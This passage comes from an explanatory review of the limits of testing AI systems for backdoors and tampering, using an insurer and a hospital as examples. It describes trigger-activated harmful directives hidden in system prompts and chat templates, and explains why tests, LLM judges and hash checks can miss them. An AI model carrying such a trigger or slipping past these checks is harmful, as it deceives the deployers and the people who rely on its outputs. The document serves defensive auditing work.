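Suppose the insurer's model misfiles every letter that contains a certain phrase and makes no other errors. The phrase appears in one test letter in 10,000, but fraudsters later put it in 20% of the post. An assessor who tests 1,000 letters has a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. The results would then be the same as for a perfect model, and the assessor couldn't tell whether the true failure rate was 0% or 20%. An estimate of 10% would be 10 points off either way, and any other estimate would be further off for one of the two models. The formula gives a minimum error of 4.5 points, about half of what this reasoning implies, so the theorem if anything understates the error.

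The theorem fits an outside assessor who tests the model before it goes into use better than it fits a deployer, because a deployer such as the insurer can also check the letters it receives. Once 20% of letters contain the phrase, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a clerk who reads the sample will see the errors. This is another reason to keep checking random letters after the initial tests. But these checks help only after the attack has begun, and only if the attacker sends many letters. A fraudster who sends one letter for one large claim will probably escape them.

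A second theorem covers assessors who use earlier results to choose each test. Srivastava scatters the triggers over the possible inputs without any pattern, so each new test has the same probability ε of hitting one, however the assessor chooses it. The chance of finding a trigger in m tests is then at most mε, or 10% in the example.

This limits detection, but the theorem's bound on the error in estimated risk is tiny, about 0.002 percentage points in the example, because the proof makes triggers as rare in use as in testing. The result also depends on the lack of any pattern. As Srivastava acknowledges, both proofs use worst-case models, and they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

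### Different systems that pass the same tests

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a whole deployed system: the model, the system prompt, the tools and documents the model can use, the supporting software, and any program that edits the answers afterwards. Its indistinguishability result states that for every system that passes a finite set of tests, there is another that differs in at least one component and gets the same verdict on every test.

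Because the set of test inputs is finite, someone can alter a component so that the outputs change only on inputs outside it. Saved test results therefore can't prove which system produced them. This applies to every deployer, but it shows only that such an altered system exists, and that system might be harmless. A tamperer who has never seen the insurer's private test letters can't tailor a system to them, and usually gets around this by using a trigger too rare to appear in the tests.

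A second result shows how much random testing can achieve. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' output distributions on the test inputs (the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap). With N independent random tests,

power ≤ false alarm rate + Nε

If ε is zero, no test can do better than guessing, however many inputs it uses. For the trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs, ε is at most 10⁻⁹, so the power of a test with 100,000 inputs is at most 0.01 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

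Under the same theorem, if ε is above zero, some test can tell the two systems apart with a number of samples that grows with 1/ε². For a difference of 1%, the proof uses about 74,000 samples to keep the error rate below 5%. But the best test depends on how the systems differ, which a deployer looking for unknown tampering doesn't know. Both parts of the theorem assume that the tester draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution, so they don't cover directed searches.

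Su and colleagues also built a hidden instruction of this kind by adding to a system prompt a harmful directive that took effect only when a certain word appeared in the user's message. On 120 ordinary tasks, one altered system made the same decisions as the original every time. On 58 prompts with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. For the two other models they tried, the figures were 48% and 100%.

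They treat the 120 matching decisions as proof that ε was zero, but the matches show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.5% of decisions on similar tasks had changed. For the other models, the guarantee was only that at least 96.6% of decisions would match, which allows about four changes in 120 tasks. A deployer could have noticed that many changes by comparing the answers one by one.

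The claim in the paper's title also needs qualifying. A simple rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of outputs from tampered systems, and a judge based on GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. But the judge also accepted more outputs from the untampered system, 99.7% compared with the scorer's 97.6%. Both checked whether answers were acceptable, and many answers from tampered systems were. When the researchers prompted the same judge to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of outputs from the untampered system and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt, so it did not help detect altered prompts.

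### What tests and directed searches can catch

Statistical tests catch tampering that changes ordinary behaviour. In experiments by Su and colleagues, editing the system's answers after the model had written them reduced the share that the rule-based scorer accepted from 97.6% to 61.9%, a fall that a few dozen tests would reveal. Replacing a model with one less than a quarter of its size was also visible on average, but replacing it with one of similar ability was not. Comparison with a reference can also detect harmful further training, as Richter and colleagues found for models that had lost their safety training.

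The tests worked best where they examined the behaviour that the tampering had changed. For example, none of the edited answers passed the tasks on keeping secrets, but most passed the other tasks. The insurer should therefore include tests of what an attacker would want from its model. If it uses the model to draft replies, it could test it with letters that press for an unauthorised payment, even though few customers send such letters.

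A directed search uses each result to choose the next test, and it can find weaknesses that random sampling would never reach. For example, if the model returns precise confidence scores, the hospital can start from the X-ray at a distance of 1 from the boundary, change one pixel slightly at a time, and record the effect on the score. If the classifier is linear, the hospital can find the exact direction to the boundary with 10,001 requests. The importance-splitting method of Tit and colleagues, described in the last section, would need about 500 rounds, or 20,000 requests, to reach a noise pattern that occurs once in 10²³ draws. The same principle applies to real networks, but they are harder to search because the best direction changes from point to point.

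Such searches depend on getting a signal before the failure occurs. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the model's confidence falls slightly with each correct word, a tester can find the words one at a time, with at most 50,000 requests. If nothing changes until all five are in place, the tester would have to try half of the sequences on average, which would take about 1.6 million years at a million requests a second.

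Finding a harmful input proves that the weakness exists, and the deployer can show the input to the provider. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no weakness exists, because it shows only that one method failed with the resources available. An attacker may have more time or a better method, or may already know the trigger because they planted it.

### The case for deeper access

Outside assessors could do more if they had access to more than the outputs. An assessor who has the weights of a linear classifier can read the direction to the boundary from them without sending any requests. For a neural network, an assessor can use the weights to calculate the most damaging small change to an input in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. The assessor could also run as many tests as needed without the provider's systems recognising them, and could inspect the training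 data for poisoned examples.

Srivastava's formal case for this kind of access is less convincing than the informal one. Srivastava proposes using a probe that reads the model's internal signals and marks inputs on which the hidden behaviour is active. The theorem assumes that data from actual use is available and that the assessor already has a probe that does better than chance, but getting such a probe is the hard part.

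The correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 90% of inputs with the trigger and 90% of inputs without it, the trigger is present in 20% of inputs, and the model fails on exactly those inputs. The paper's formula would then put the failure rate on inputs with the trigger at 78% instead of 100%. The theorem's recommended sample sizes are therefore unreliable.

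Deployers can answer narrower questions with simpler forms of access. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Su and colleagues propose that providers publish a hash for each component of a system. A deployer could then compare these with the running system's hashes and detect a change in any listed component without testing. In their main experiments, this check flagged every tampered system and no untampered ones.

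The check covers only what is on the list. When the researchers hid the harmful directive in the chat template, the file that formats each conversation for the model, all the hashes still matched, and 86% of outputs were harmful when the trigger was present. The provider could also report false hashes, unless signed records or special hardware verify them. Matching hashes show only that the listed components haven't changed, so a component that had a backdoor when the provider first listed it will still pass the check.

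Each kind of access has a cost for the provider.

| Access | What the assessor can do with it | Cost or risk for the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence scores | Search for failures step by step | Customers can use the scores to copy the model |
| Hashes of components | Detect any change to a listed component | Harmless changes also need explaining |
| Weights | Calculate attacks and examine internal signals | A leak gives away the product and helps attackers |
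| Training data and records | Look for poisoned examples | Exposure of trade secrets and personal data |

Le Merrer and Trédan note that attackers have already used confidence scores to copy models, so a provider may have a good reason to withhold the scores. The main drawback of hashes is extra work. In the trials by Su and colleagues, rewording the system prompt and installing a minor software update both changed the hashes, although neither changed any of the system's decisions. Sharing weights carries a far more serious risk, because a provider can't take back a leaked copy, and anyone who has one can calculate attacks just as an assessor would.

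These drawbacks are a reason to limit who gets access rather than to refuse it to everyone. One workable arrangement builds on Vadlamani and colleagues' middle level of access, which is for trusted outside auditors. An assessor examines the weights and training records on the provider's machines and publishes its findings with the hashes of the system it examined. The hospital never sees the weights, but it can check the hashes to confirm that the findings apply to the system it uses. This examination could miss some backdoors, but it would still find many weaknesses that the hospital has no chance of finding alone. A hospital that buys a system for diagnosis has good grounds to ask for such an examination in the contract.
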